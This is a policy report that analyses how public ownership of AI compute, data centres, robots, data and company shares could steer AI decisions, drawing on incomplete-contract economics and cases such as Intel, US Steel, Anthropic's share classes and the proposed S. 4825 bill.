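# Steering AI through public ownership of compute, robots and data infrastructure

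## What could a government own, and what would it mean to steer AI by owning it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as ChatGPT depend on specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the land and electricity that the data centres use. Private companies own most of this infrastructure, along with the models that run on it. A government that wants a say in what those companies build can make rules for them. It can also become an owner, by taking shares in the companies, building its own data centres, or keeping title to things the companies need, such as land and data. A government, public fund or other public body that does this is a public owner. Steering AI by owning it means using ownership rights to change what would otherwise have been decided about building or deploying AI.

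This report compares public ownership with two kinds of rule, licensing and rules based on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it, so a company would need a permit before it trained or released a model, much as a drug maker needs one before it sells a drug. The authority can attach conditions to the permit and can withdraw it. Under rules based on compute, the law sets an amount of training computation, called a compute threshold, and a developer who exceeds it takes on legal duties such as testing the model or reporting to an authority. The developer doesn't need permission to exceed the threshold unless lawmakers have tied a licence to it.

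Governments have already begun to own parts of AI production. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) surveyed nine governments that were developing or planning public AI infrastructure, including the United Kingdom, India, Singapore and China. In August 2025, the United States agreed to take a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A bill in Congress, S. 4825, would move half the shares of certain AI companies into a government fund, along with their voting rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

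### The layers of AI production

Sitaraman and Parek describe the AI supply chain as a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, meaning chips and the photolithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The second is data centres, servers and cables, the third is data and models, and the fourth is the applications that people use. *Public AI*, which condenses a white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future, instead gives compute, data and models a layer each. Neither scheme has a separate layer for land, power or robots, though a government can own all of them.

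Chips are the most expensive thing for a government to keep owning. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that servers and networking equipment generally last six years and data centres seven to forty (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on the short-lived equipment. A public body that buys chips will therefore have to replace them within a few years to keep pace with private companies, but a site it owns can last for decades.

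Companies often don't own the data centres they use. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns only 20% of two large projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for Meta. A government could likewise be a landlord to AI companies without owning shares in them. It could also own only the land or the power supply. New York State chose Buffalo for the computing centre of Empire AI, a research programme it funds with partner universities, because hydropower is plentiful there. The state paid for the centre but relies on the universities' scientists for technical decisions, so public funding does not guarantee that officials make the decisions.

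Governments already hold a great deal of data, including health records, tax files and maps. *Public AI* recommends "public data commons" for sensitive material, in which a trusted steward controls who gets access and on what terms. Control of access matters most, because a company that has copied a dataset no longer needs its owner.

Legal ownership of a trained model likewise gives little control unless the owner also keeps the model's weights secure. The weights are essentially a file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. But models and data are easier for a public body to produce than hardware. *Public AI* expects most public projects to keep depending on commercial suppliers for compute, with fewer such dependencies for data and models.

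Shares in a company give a government an indirect stake in several layers at once. Alphabet, for example, owns data centres, models and applications. Its shareholders have a claim on its profits and, with most classes of share, a vote at its meetings, but they do not own those assets.

Robots bring AI into physical work in factories, warehouses, hospitals and streets. They usually belong to the employer that bought them, and in many countries the state is a very large employer. A government that runs hospitals or ports could become a major owner of robots through ordinary purchasing, with no stake in any AI company. Robots, AI systems and data centres together make up the machinery of automated production, meaning goods and services produced with little human labour.

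### Income and the right to decide

Ownership brings a claim on income and a right to decide, and the two can be separated quite easily. The claim on income covers dividends and any rise in the asset's value. The right to decide covers what happens to the asset, including whatever laws and contracts leave open. Economists call the right to make those remaining decisions residual control rights.

Some arrangements offer the public income but no control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said it will commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The fund is a new entity inside the company, as Boston 25 News reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Its money may one day reach the public, but no government gets a vote.

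A public owner can also hold ordinary shares that let it profit from a company but give it almost no say in how the company is run. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests the country's oil and gas revenue, held 0.05% of SpaceX at the end of June 2026, worth $1.22 billion. Elon Musk controlled more than 80% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026), so he could outvote the fund on everything.

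The US government has limited formal control over Intel, even though the deal was to make it the company's largest shareholder (commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel*, 2026). The Commerce Department must generally vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions for matters such as votes that could jeopardise the funding agreement (Kasanmascheff, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, 2026). It has no seat on the board. Phillips, in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026), puts the value of the stake at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, but the government's formal rights over Intel were the same on both dates.

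People who favour public stakes disagree about whether they want control or income. The sponsors of S. 4825 ask for votes and board seats. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would cap or suspend the government's votes, put the shares in a ring-fenced fund, and leave safety to general laws and independent regulators. A stake on Kalash's terms might spread AI's profits more widely, but by design it would not steer AI. Steering depends on the right to decide, and income matters only where it strengthens or weakens that right.

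### The forms public ownership takes

Governments can combine the forms below, and Sitaraman and Parek found that many countries use different approaches at different layers.

- A minority stake is a holding of less than half a company's shares. Its influence depends on the votes attached and on how widely other investors have spread theirs.
- A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto named decisions, such as a sale or a relocation, whatever the size of the holding. It is close to pure control with no income.
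- A majority stake carries more than half the votes and so, normally, the power to choose the board.
- A state company belongs wholly or almost wholly to the government, which appoints its managers.
- Public compute is computing capacity that a public body owns or allocates. Allocating is not owning: in the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, Sitaraman and Parek note, most of what researchers received was donated by AI firms and other private bodies.
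- Public land leased out leaves the data centre in private hands while the government keeps title to the site and writes conditions into the lease.
- A public option is a publicly run service, for instance a state-built model, that people can use alongside private ones.

A sovereign wealth fund can own any of the shareholdings on this list, and its mandate may matter as much as the size of its stake. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese state investment funds often obtain some decision-making rights along with their shares in AI firms. Norway's fund follows a market benchmark set by its finance ministry.

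### Six decisions

"Steering AI" is too vague to test, because a public owner might have great influence over where a data centre goes and none over what runs inside it. For every instrument, we therefore consider the same six decisions and ask whether a public owner could change the outcome of each, and how.

1. Delaying a model's release. Once a model is on sale, a flaw or a dangerous ability reaches a very large number of users at once, so time for testing is worth most just before that point.
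2. Pausing a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Some risks arise before release, while staff test the model or put it to work internally, and a pause leaves expensive chips idle, which gives a company a reason to carry on.
3. Protecting a model's weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and nobody can call the copy back.
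4. Limiting the use of AI to do AI research inside a company. Such use could speed up development beyond what outsiders can check, and it takes place where customers and officials rarely see it.
5. Choosing which human work a system should replace. Engineers can design for helping a nurse or for doing without one, and the choice affects jobs and wages long before any law on employment applies.
6. Reaching a model built abroad or published with open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download. Restraint at home achieves much less if an equally capable model is available from somewhere else.

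The developer decides on release, training, security and internal research, mostly in private. Employers who buy the system partly decide whether it replaces human work. Foreign and open-weight models are the hardest to steer through ownership, since shares in a domestic company give a government no rights over a foreign competitor or over model weights already on other people's computers.

### Who owns AI production today

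Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally of their October guidance. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion and Microsoft for about $170 billion, figures that Chittum (2026) also gives in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Most of the four companies' spending goes to AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

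Much of this money no longer comes out of current earnings. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the companies, with Oracle added, spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. That may matter to a government that wants to buy a stake, because a company that needs outside money has more reason to accept a new shareholder's terms. Intel, for example, was short of cash when it made its deal with Washington.

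Public holdings are worth a lot in dollars but are small shares of the companies. The table lists some of the biggest holdings. The Norwegian figures come from The Business Times' *Norway wealth fund posts record US$184 billion profit* (2026) and predate a sharp fall in technology shares that autumn.

| Public owner | Company | Share held | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's wealth fund | Nvidia (AI chips) | 1.28% | $62 billion | 30 June 2026 |
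| Norway's wealth fund | Alphabet | 1.17% | $50 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Norway's wealth fund | Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Norway's wealth fund | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing | 1.7% | $34 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| United States | Intel | 9.9% | $24 billion | 6 November 2026 |

The Intel figure slightly overstates the government's stake. Kasanmascheff explains that the 9.9% includes shares that Intel set aside and hands over only as further federal payments arrive. In late September, up to 135 million of the 433 million shares, nearly a third, were still set aside. The government's holdings extend well beyond Intel. The Los Angeles Times commentary counts stakes in dozens of public companies, and the Congressional Research Service reports that many of the government's deals with private firms are in critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing.

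Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in AI companies such as Nvidia because it invests across the whole stock market, holding on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world. Technology made up about 32% of its shares at mid-year, up from about 20% five years before. Its deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, called this "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken" in Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026).

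A government that wanted more than this would have to pay a lot. At the value implied by Norway's holding, buying the same percentage stake in Nvidia as the US government has in Intel would have cost about $480 billion in June, a fifth of the Norwegian fund. The US government got its Intel shares for $8.9 billion in grants it had awarded but not yet paid. The sovereign AI venture fund that the United Kingdom launched in 2026 has £500 million, around $675 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much in about eight hours.

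## Why might an owner get what a regulator cannot?

Buying shares or building data centres costs a government far more than passing a law, and a law can bind companies that the government doesn't own. The economic argument for owning anyway starts from the fact that rules can't cover every decision, so someone has to make the ones they leave open.

### The decisions nobody wrote down

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as holding the residual rights. In its example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the press decides whether the run happens. If the printer owns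 it, the publisher can probably still get the extra copies, but the printer can hold out for a higher price.

Suppose a law requires AI companies to test each new model before release. Midway through a training run, staff notice that the unfinished model has become very good at AI research, and their managers want to use it to develop its successor straight away. The law doesn't apply because the company isn't releasing the model. The company owns the computers and the model, so it decides. A government that owned them could refuse the same day.

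Unlike the publisher, a government can take rights as well as buy them. Grossman and Hart allow for this by defining an owner's rights over an asset as all those the owner hasn't given away and the government or somebody else hasn't taken by force. Lawmakers could forbid the internal use of the unfinished model, but they would have to hear about it, agree on wording and perhaps defend the ban in court, and by then the successor may exist. So an owner's main advantages over a regulator are that it can act sooner and doesn't have to name the problem beforehand. An owner can also sign those advantages away, as the US government largely did at Intel.

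*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. A customer who dislikes a firm's work can only stop dealing with the whole firm, whereas its owner can dismiss one person and keep the rest. People whose productivity depends on the asset therefore care what its owner wants, even on matters their contracts don't cover.

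They illustrate this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich passenger and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the passenger to agree before he can use his skill. An even three-way split gives him 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the passenger owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef splits the 240 only with the passenger. He gets 120, and learning the cuisine pays.

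A safety researcher, a government that wants the research and a company that owns the chips are in the positions of the chef, the passenger and the skipper. The company can claim a share of whatever the government would pay, so some worthwhile research won't happen. Public ownership of the chips removes the company from the bargain. The comparison fails where the company supplies more than chips, because its engineers and unreleased models are much harder to replace than a skipper.

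Ownership has a drawback even when the owner means well, because managers who expect to be overruled invest less in the business. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner can't promise to interfere only when interference helps, since residual rights are the ones that nobody can spell out in advance. *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt, 1995) summarises an example from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. A manager could make an investment that would benefit her inside the firm, but she doesn't, because she expects the government that owns the firm to redirect it to some outside use. Researchers at a publicly owned lab might likewise invest less in their work if they expected the government to give their results to everybody.

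### When ownership makes no difference

Economists have found it hard to explain why ownership matters. Schmidt traces the puzzle to debates about socialism in the 1930s. In principle, a government could run a firm as a private owner would, with the same pay and incentives, and intervene only where it could do better. Oliver Williamson called this selective intervention, and it implies that a state firm should never do worse than a private one.

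In 1987, David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz showed that private ownership can also achieve public goals. In their scheme, the government auctions the right to run a firm and promises the winner a payment equal to the social value of the firm's output. The winner bears the costs and collects the full social value, so the most profitable choice is also the best one for the public. This works even if the government knows little about the firm's costs. If enough bidders compete, the auction price returns the expected profit to the government. An AI company under such a contract would lose 50 whenever it did 50 of harm to outsiders, so it would take that harm into account even without a public owner.

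Schmidt explains that the result depends on two conditions. The parties must be able to write a complete contract at the auction, setting a value for the firm's output in every situation that could arise during its life, and payments between them must have no limit. Without a complete contract, a bidder holds back because the government could force worse terms on the firm once its owner has sunk money into it.

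Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, fall far short of the first condition. Developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so nobody could have priced its abilities years earlier. The second condition fails for large accidents, since a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets. The auction would also attract few bidders, which might leave the winner with a large profit at public expense, though that affects who gets the money more than how carefully the winner runs the firm.

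Some parts of AI production come much closer to meeting the conditions. A city can measure and charge for the water and electricity a data centre uses without owning the building.

### A model of cutting corners

When contracts are incomplete, public and private ownership go wrong in different ways. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) built a model in *The Proper Scope of Government* to compare the harm each does. They mainly had prisons in mind, but they note that any regulation can be read as an incomplete contract between the government and a company.

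1. The government and a manager agree on a basic service at a fixed price. Either the manager owns the facility, or the government owns it and employs her.
2. The manager chooses how much effort to put into two kinds of change. Effort *e* finds savings worth *c*(*e*), which lower quality by *b*(*e*). Effort *i* finds improvements worth *β*(*i*) after their cost. Each unit of effort costs her 1.
3. Neither kind of change breaches the contract, which is too vague to exclude it. The government can see what the manager has done but couldn't prove it in court.
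4. Only the owner can approve a change to the facility. The two sides then renegotiate and split the gains from any new agreement equally.

A manager who owns the facility can cut costs without anyone's approval and keeps all the savings. She needs the government to pay extra for an improvement, so she bargains and gets half its value. A public employee has to bargain over both, and over only part of the gain, because the government could take part of her idea and hire somebody else to carry it out. Hart and colleagues use λ (lambda) for the fraction of the gain that can't happen without her. At λ = 1 she is irreplaceable, and at λ = 0 she gets nothing for her ideas.

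Everyone adds effort until one more unit brings in exactly its cost of 1. In the table, *c′*, *b′* and *β′* are what one more unit adds to savings, damage and improvements, respectively.

| | Effort on savings | Effort on improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c′* − *b′* = 1 | *β′* = 1 |
| Manager owns the facility | *c′* = 1 | ½ *β′* = 1 |
| Government owns the facility | (λ/2)(*c′* − *b′*) = 1 | (λ/2) *β′* = 1 |

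The private manager ignores the damage that her savings do to quality, *b′*, so she cuts costs too far. She also improves quality too little, because she keeps only half of the value she adds. The public employee considers the damage because she needs her employer's consent, but her share of any gain is so small that she does too little to cut costs or improve quality. Hart and colleagues conclude that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership is better when savings do nearly as much damage as they are worth, provided that improvements matter little or public employees have incentives about as strong as private ones.

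### The same model with an AI lab

Suppose the manager of a lab discovers that skipping some safety tests would save $20 million and do $50 million of harm to people outside the lab, and no rule or contract forbids it. If she owns the lab, she gains $20 million by cutting the tests, and society ends up $30 million worse off. If the lab has a public owner that counts the harm, she needs its permission, and it refuses. This case matters most for dangerous technology, but Hart and colleagues leave it out of their basic model, which assumes that a saving is always worth at least as much as the damage it does. They do say that the case is easy to analyse.

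Under private ownership, renegotiation can reward a manager for planning to drop the tests. A government that learned of the plan but had no power to forbid it would rather pay her to keep the tests than suffer the harm. Their agreement avoids a loss of 30, and they split that gain equally, so she collects 35, which is the 20 she would have saved plus 15. This gives her a reason to look for dangerous shortcuts and charge for not taking them. A regulator who can ban the shortcut avoids the payment, but still has to find out about it in time.

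Next, suppose she could spend 10 on a better method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models, and that the method is worth 30. Society would gain 20. If she owns the lab and bargains for half the value, she gets 15, a net gain of 5, so she develops the method. If she is a public employee with λ at one half, she gets 7.5, which doesn't cover the 10, so she doesn't develop it. She would do so only if λ were above two thirds.

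If a private lab faces both choices and nobody stops its shortcut, society loses 30 from the skipped tests and gains 20 from the detection method, for a net loss of 10. Under public ownership, society neither gains nor loses. If the skipped tests did less than 40 of harm, the private lab would be better for society than public ownership.

A private lab's incentive to develop the detection method depends on somebody paying for it. In the prison case, the government is the customer and pays. AI companies sell largely to businesses and the public, who will pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes but have little reason to pay to protect strangers. If nobody buys the detection method, the private owner earns nothing from it and skips it too. The private advantage in innovation is therefore real for the qualities that customers notice, but doubtful for some of the safety work that would justify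 public ownership.

Whether a public owner refuses the shortcut depends on whose harm it counts. If 35 of the 50 in harm fell on people abroad and the government counted only the 15 at home, it would approve the shortcut to save 20. Politicians may also be self-interested. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician tends to privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe than a future employee, and that a politician who wants to reward public-sector unions tends to keep too much in government hands.

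### Prisons, weapons and armies

In the cases that Hart and colleagues discuss, the outcome depends largely on how much a contract can specify. American prison standards cover meals in some detail, but their rules on physical force do little more than allow it as a last resort and forbid it as punishment. In Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. State evaluators suspected that the prisons recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are a very small sample. In New Jersey, a company running an immigration detention centre hired former warehouse guards, which its contract allowed. When a riot broke out there in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

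By contrast, Hart and colleagues favour private manufacturers for weapons, because a buyer can demand that a missile meet a precise performance standard and because new designs matter a great deal. They would still keep the armed forces public. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons, it could refuse to use them in an emergency until the government paid. A general might try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a company.

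AI has something in common with both. Officials can test whether a model gives out instructions for making nerve gas, at least for the questions they think to ask, and can write the required result into a purchase contract or a law. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe overall. The decision to pause a training run is closer to the case of the general, because staff may worry about a model long before they have evidence that a court would accept. An owner can pause the run because of that worry, but a regulator usually has to find a breach first, unless lawmakers have let it stop runs on suspicion. A regulator with that much discretion has part of an owner's power.

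### What an owner can see

An owner must know about a harmful shortcut to refuse it. Schmidt argues that ownership brings inside knowledge. A firm's owner controls its accounts and can choose between depreciation methods or change the prices its divisions charge each other, so outsiders see figures that the owner has shaped. Schmidt suggests that the British government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about British Telecom after privatizing it.

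Grossman and Hart assumed that an outsider can contract for any audit that an owner could carry out, though a footnote allows that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. They seem to be right about things an inspector can list in advance, since a law can require test results or records of computing use. But a law that demanded whatever turns out to be important would be much harder to enforce. An owner with control can ask the engineers what worried them last week, and can replace a manager who gets in the way.

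Managers still know more than owners do. In Schmidt's model, a public owner learns the firm's costs but can't observe how hard the manager worked to reduce them. The owner of an AI lab might likewise read every test report without knowing how hard the testers had looked for problems. A government with a tenth of the shares and no board seat would see little more than any other shareholder.

Knowing more can even make an owner weaker. Suppose that a state-owned lab gets 40 to build a model worth 50, spends it all, and needs another 30 to finish. The government would have liked to rule out extra money from the start. But with the 40 gone, another 30 buys something worth 50, so the government pays, and the public has spent 70. Managers who expect this have little reason to stay within 40. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, in which the firm expects the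 state to cover its losses. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, class it as a commitment problem and note that economists apply the concept to market economies as well as socialist ones.

A government can limit its own later choices by selling a firm. In Schmidt's model, a government that has sold the firm no longer knows the firm's true costs. To discourage exaggeration, it orders less output from a firm that claims high costs and pays it a smaller subsidy. A firm whose costs really are low keeps some profit, and that prospect makes its manager work to reduce them. The manager of the state firm gets a fixed wage either way and makes no extra effort. The drawback of the stricter budget is that the private firm produces too little when its costs really are high. Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig, whose work Schmidt also describes, saw another benefit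 in the government knowing less about a firm, because officials then find it harder to use the firm for their own purposes.

A soft budget could help or hurt safety. A lab that expects the state to rescue it can afford to leave its chips idle during a pause, which a company short of cash may feel unable to do. But the lab also has less to lose from an accident if the state will pay for the damage.

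### Which features of AI favour which side

The strongest argument for public ownership is that safety is hard to specify, and whoever owns the lab makes the decisions that the rules leave open. The risk of large harm to outsiders is another argument for it. Hart and colleagues find that private supply works best when buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, because a firm that cuts corners then loses business. An AI company's customers can judge whether it writes good code, but competing for them gives the company no reason to protect anyone else. Liability law fills part of that gap, but only up to what the company can pay.

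The need for innovation favours private owners. If a public lab fell behind, it would still control its own models, but they would no longer be the important ones.

Fast change strengthens the arguments both for and against public ownership. It creates more decisions that no rule foresaw, and a government that often changes its mind would have to buy a private contractor's consent each time. This is one reason Hart and colleagues wouldn't contract out foreign policy. But fast change also requires the owner to have expertise and decide quickly, and an owner who often steps in discourages the people who do the work.

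Andrei Shleifer, who co-wrote the 1997 model, argued against public ownership in *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998). He wrote that governments can meet many social goals through contracts and regulation, without owning anything, and that private ownership supplies the incentive to innovate. He thought competition, reputation, the option of non-profit providers, and patronage and corruption in government all strengthen the case for private ownership. His argument is persuasive where officials can describe what they want, but much weaker for a lab's internal decisions about technology that its own staff don't fully understand.

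Of the six decisions, an owner should have the greatest advantage over a regulator in delaying a release, pausing a training run and limiting AI research inside a company, because these require someone to refuse something that no rule mentions. Protecting a model's weights depends more on steady, inventive work than on permission, so public employees' weak incentives put a state-run lab at a disadvantage. The owner of the machines has more say than the owner of the lab over which work to automate.

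Owning the physical asset may not be enough, either. Hart and colleagues observe that a government which owns a prison but sells a company the right to operate it for some years gives up the residual rights for those years. A government that leases out a data centre does the same, except for any rights it reserves in the lease. And with foreign and open-weight models, the government has no asset to keep people away from, a power that Hart and Moore treat as the whole of ownership.

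## How much control do shares in AI companies give a government?

Shareholders in an AI company elect its directors, but they don't decide when it releases a model. The directors hire and fire the chief executive, who runs the company. Shareholders also vote on a few large changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document). They can make proposals on other subjects, but in the United States these are usually only advisory. A government that wants to use its shares to delay a release therefore has to elect directors who will insist on the delay, or convince the current directors that they will lose their seats if they refuse.

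### How a holding turns into decisions

The class of a share can matter more than the number a government owns. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but a government that bought every share on offer would still lose any general vote on which the founders agreed. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of those votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company. The share's weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so new investors can't dilute it.

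Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). Neither special share carries any claim on profits. Even the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, and would have to choose directors willing to do so (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

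Legal duties also limit what a government's nominee can do, because a director owes them to the company and all its shareholders. At an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, shareholders could sue a director who delayed a profitable product purely to protect people outside the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A government nominee there would have more room to argue for a delay, but the other directors could weigh those interests differently.

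Investors can also negotiate rights that don't depend on how many votes they have. Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) notes that a private-equity firm would typically negotiate covenants (promises about how the company will behave), information rights and consent rights. Consent rights are vetoes over specific decisions, like the vetoes a golden share carries.

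### Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

Since 2025, the US government has tried several combinations of these rights. For decades it had offered companies grants and tax incentives but generally avoided owning them, and the August 2025 Intel deal broke with that practice, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The government has no board seat at Intel and, according to Observer, no information rights. It has promised to vote its 9.9% stake with the board on most matters, which helps Intel's management. If every share were voted, shareholders who wanted to replace a director would need more than 55% of the votes the government doesn't hold.

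One term of the Intel deal discourages the company from selling control of its factories, even though the government can't vote against a sale. The government received a warrant, a right to buy roughly another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's holding in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. At a share price of about $55, the price implied by the value of the government's stake in early November 2026, using the warrant would earn the government more than $8 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

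A month before the Intel deal, the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and become its largest shareholder with about 15%. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for its magnet metals for ten years and committed to buying everything a planned magnet factory produced. These contracts probably affect what MP Materials builds far more than the shares do, and the department could have signed them without buying any shares. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, recommends such long-term contracts instead of equity, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*.

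At US Steel, the government has almost no financial interest but strong rights. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received one golden share. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, published a list of what the company couldn't do without the president's consent:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States
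- change its name
- reduce or delay its promised investments
- move production or jobs abroad
- close or idle plants before agreed dates

Other vetoes concerned acquisitions and the sourcing of raw materials. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the company the government would use its rights to block the plan, and US Steel reversed it.

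A government could write a similar list for an AI company. The company might need the government's consent to release a model trained above some compute threshold, to transfer a model's weights to another company, or to move training abroad. Like any contract, the list would cover only the decisions its drafters thought of. It would also let the government block decisions but not initiate them. A veto could keep a lab from closing its safety team, for example, but it wouldn't make the team effective.

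People disagree about how much influence Washington has gained through its deals. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls the stakes bids for control, while Observer worries that company managers will treat the investments as a windfall. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the news site Semafor that stakes in the AI supply chain could give leverage to a president who wanted to regulate the industry. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes his remark as a warning.

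A president can put pressure on a company by threatening its contracts, export licences or grants, whether or not the government owns shares in it. President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the government owned any Intel shares, and the chief executive kept his job. Shares increase the government's control only when they come with votes or vetoes, or when the company expects the government to protect its investment.

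### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

AI companies have offered the public a share of their value but, so far, very little control. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Weeks after senators introduced a bill to take half of each large AI company, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered the Trump administration a stake in OpenAI, reportedly 5%. Altman suggested that other AI companies do the same. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) discusses both plans. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* said possible motives for Altman's offer included winning Trump's favour and securing government contracts.

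A 5% stake in OpenAI would give a government little power even if the shares had votes, because shareholders don't choose the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business.

The findings in the Senate bill quote Anthropic's suggestion that a sovereign wealth fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread wealth. The Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026 is different because Anthropic itself will own it. The fund starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the shares are Class N, which have no votes on general matters. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, recommended giving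 the shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). If those shares stayed in Class N, the public wouldn't get a vote on general matters either.

### Half of every class

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It was still a proposal in early November, when Wu compared it with Altman's offer. Congress has been closer to acting on a narrower idea in the Senate's annual defence bill, which would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037 in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI companies.

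S. 4825 would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from one or more of four businesses: AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, AI services, and advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a number the Treasury secretary would adjust each year as training methods improved. Compute thresholds usually trigger duties such as testing, but this one helps to trigger a change of ownership. The robotics category covers companies that research or make robots, so a warehouse operator that only bought them would not be covered. A lab that trained a very powerful model, used it internally and sold nothing would probably not be covered either, because it would have no receipts.

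Each covered company would have to issue new shares to the government, in the same proportions as its existing share classes, until the government held 50% of the total. Company charters couldn't prevent this. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government's fund. If a company issued too few, the penalty would raise the government's stake to 60%, giving it outright control.

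The matching rule would also make it expensive to pay for chips by selling shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the fund has taken half, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. They will pay only what their shares are worth after the fund receives its matching shares. The company is then worth $110 billion and the fund owns $55 billion of it, so $5 billion has moved to the fund from the existing private shareholders. Those shareholders would have good reason to prefer that the company borrow or build more slowly.

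Another clause would require the FTC to make each covered company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The fund would then take half of the separated AI business. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate its AI business from its advertising business, which funds much of its spending on data centres. Companies with other lines of business also couldn't own shares in AI companies. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic.

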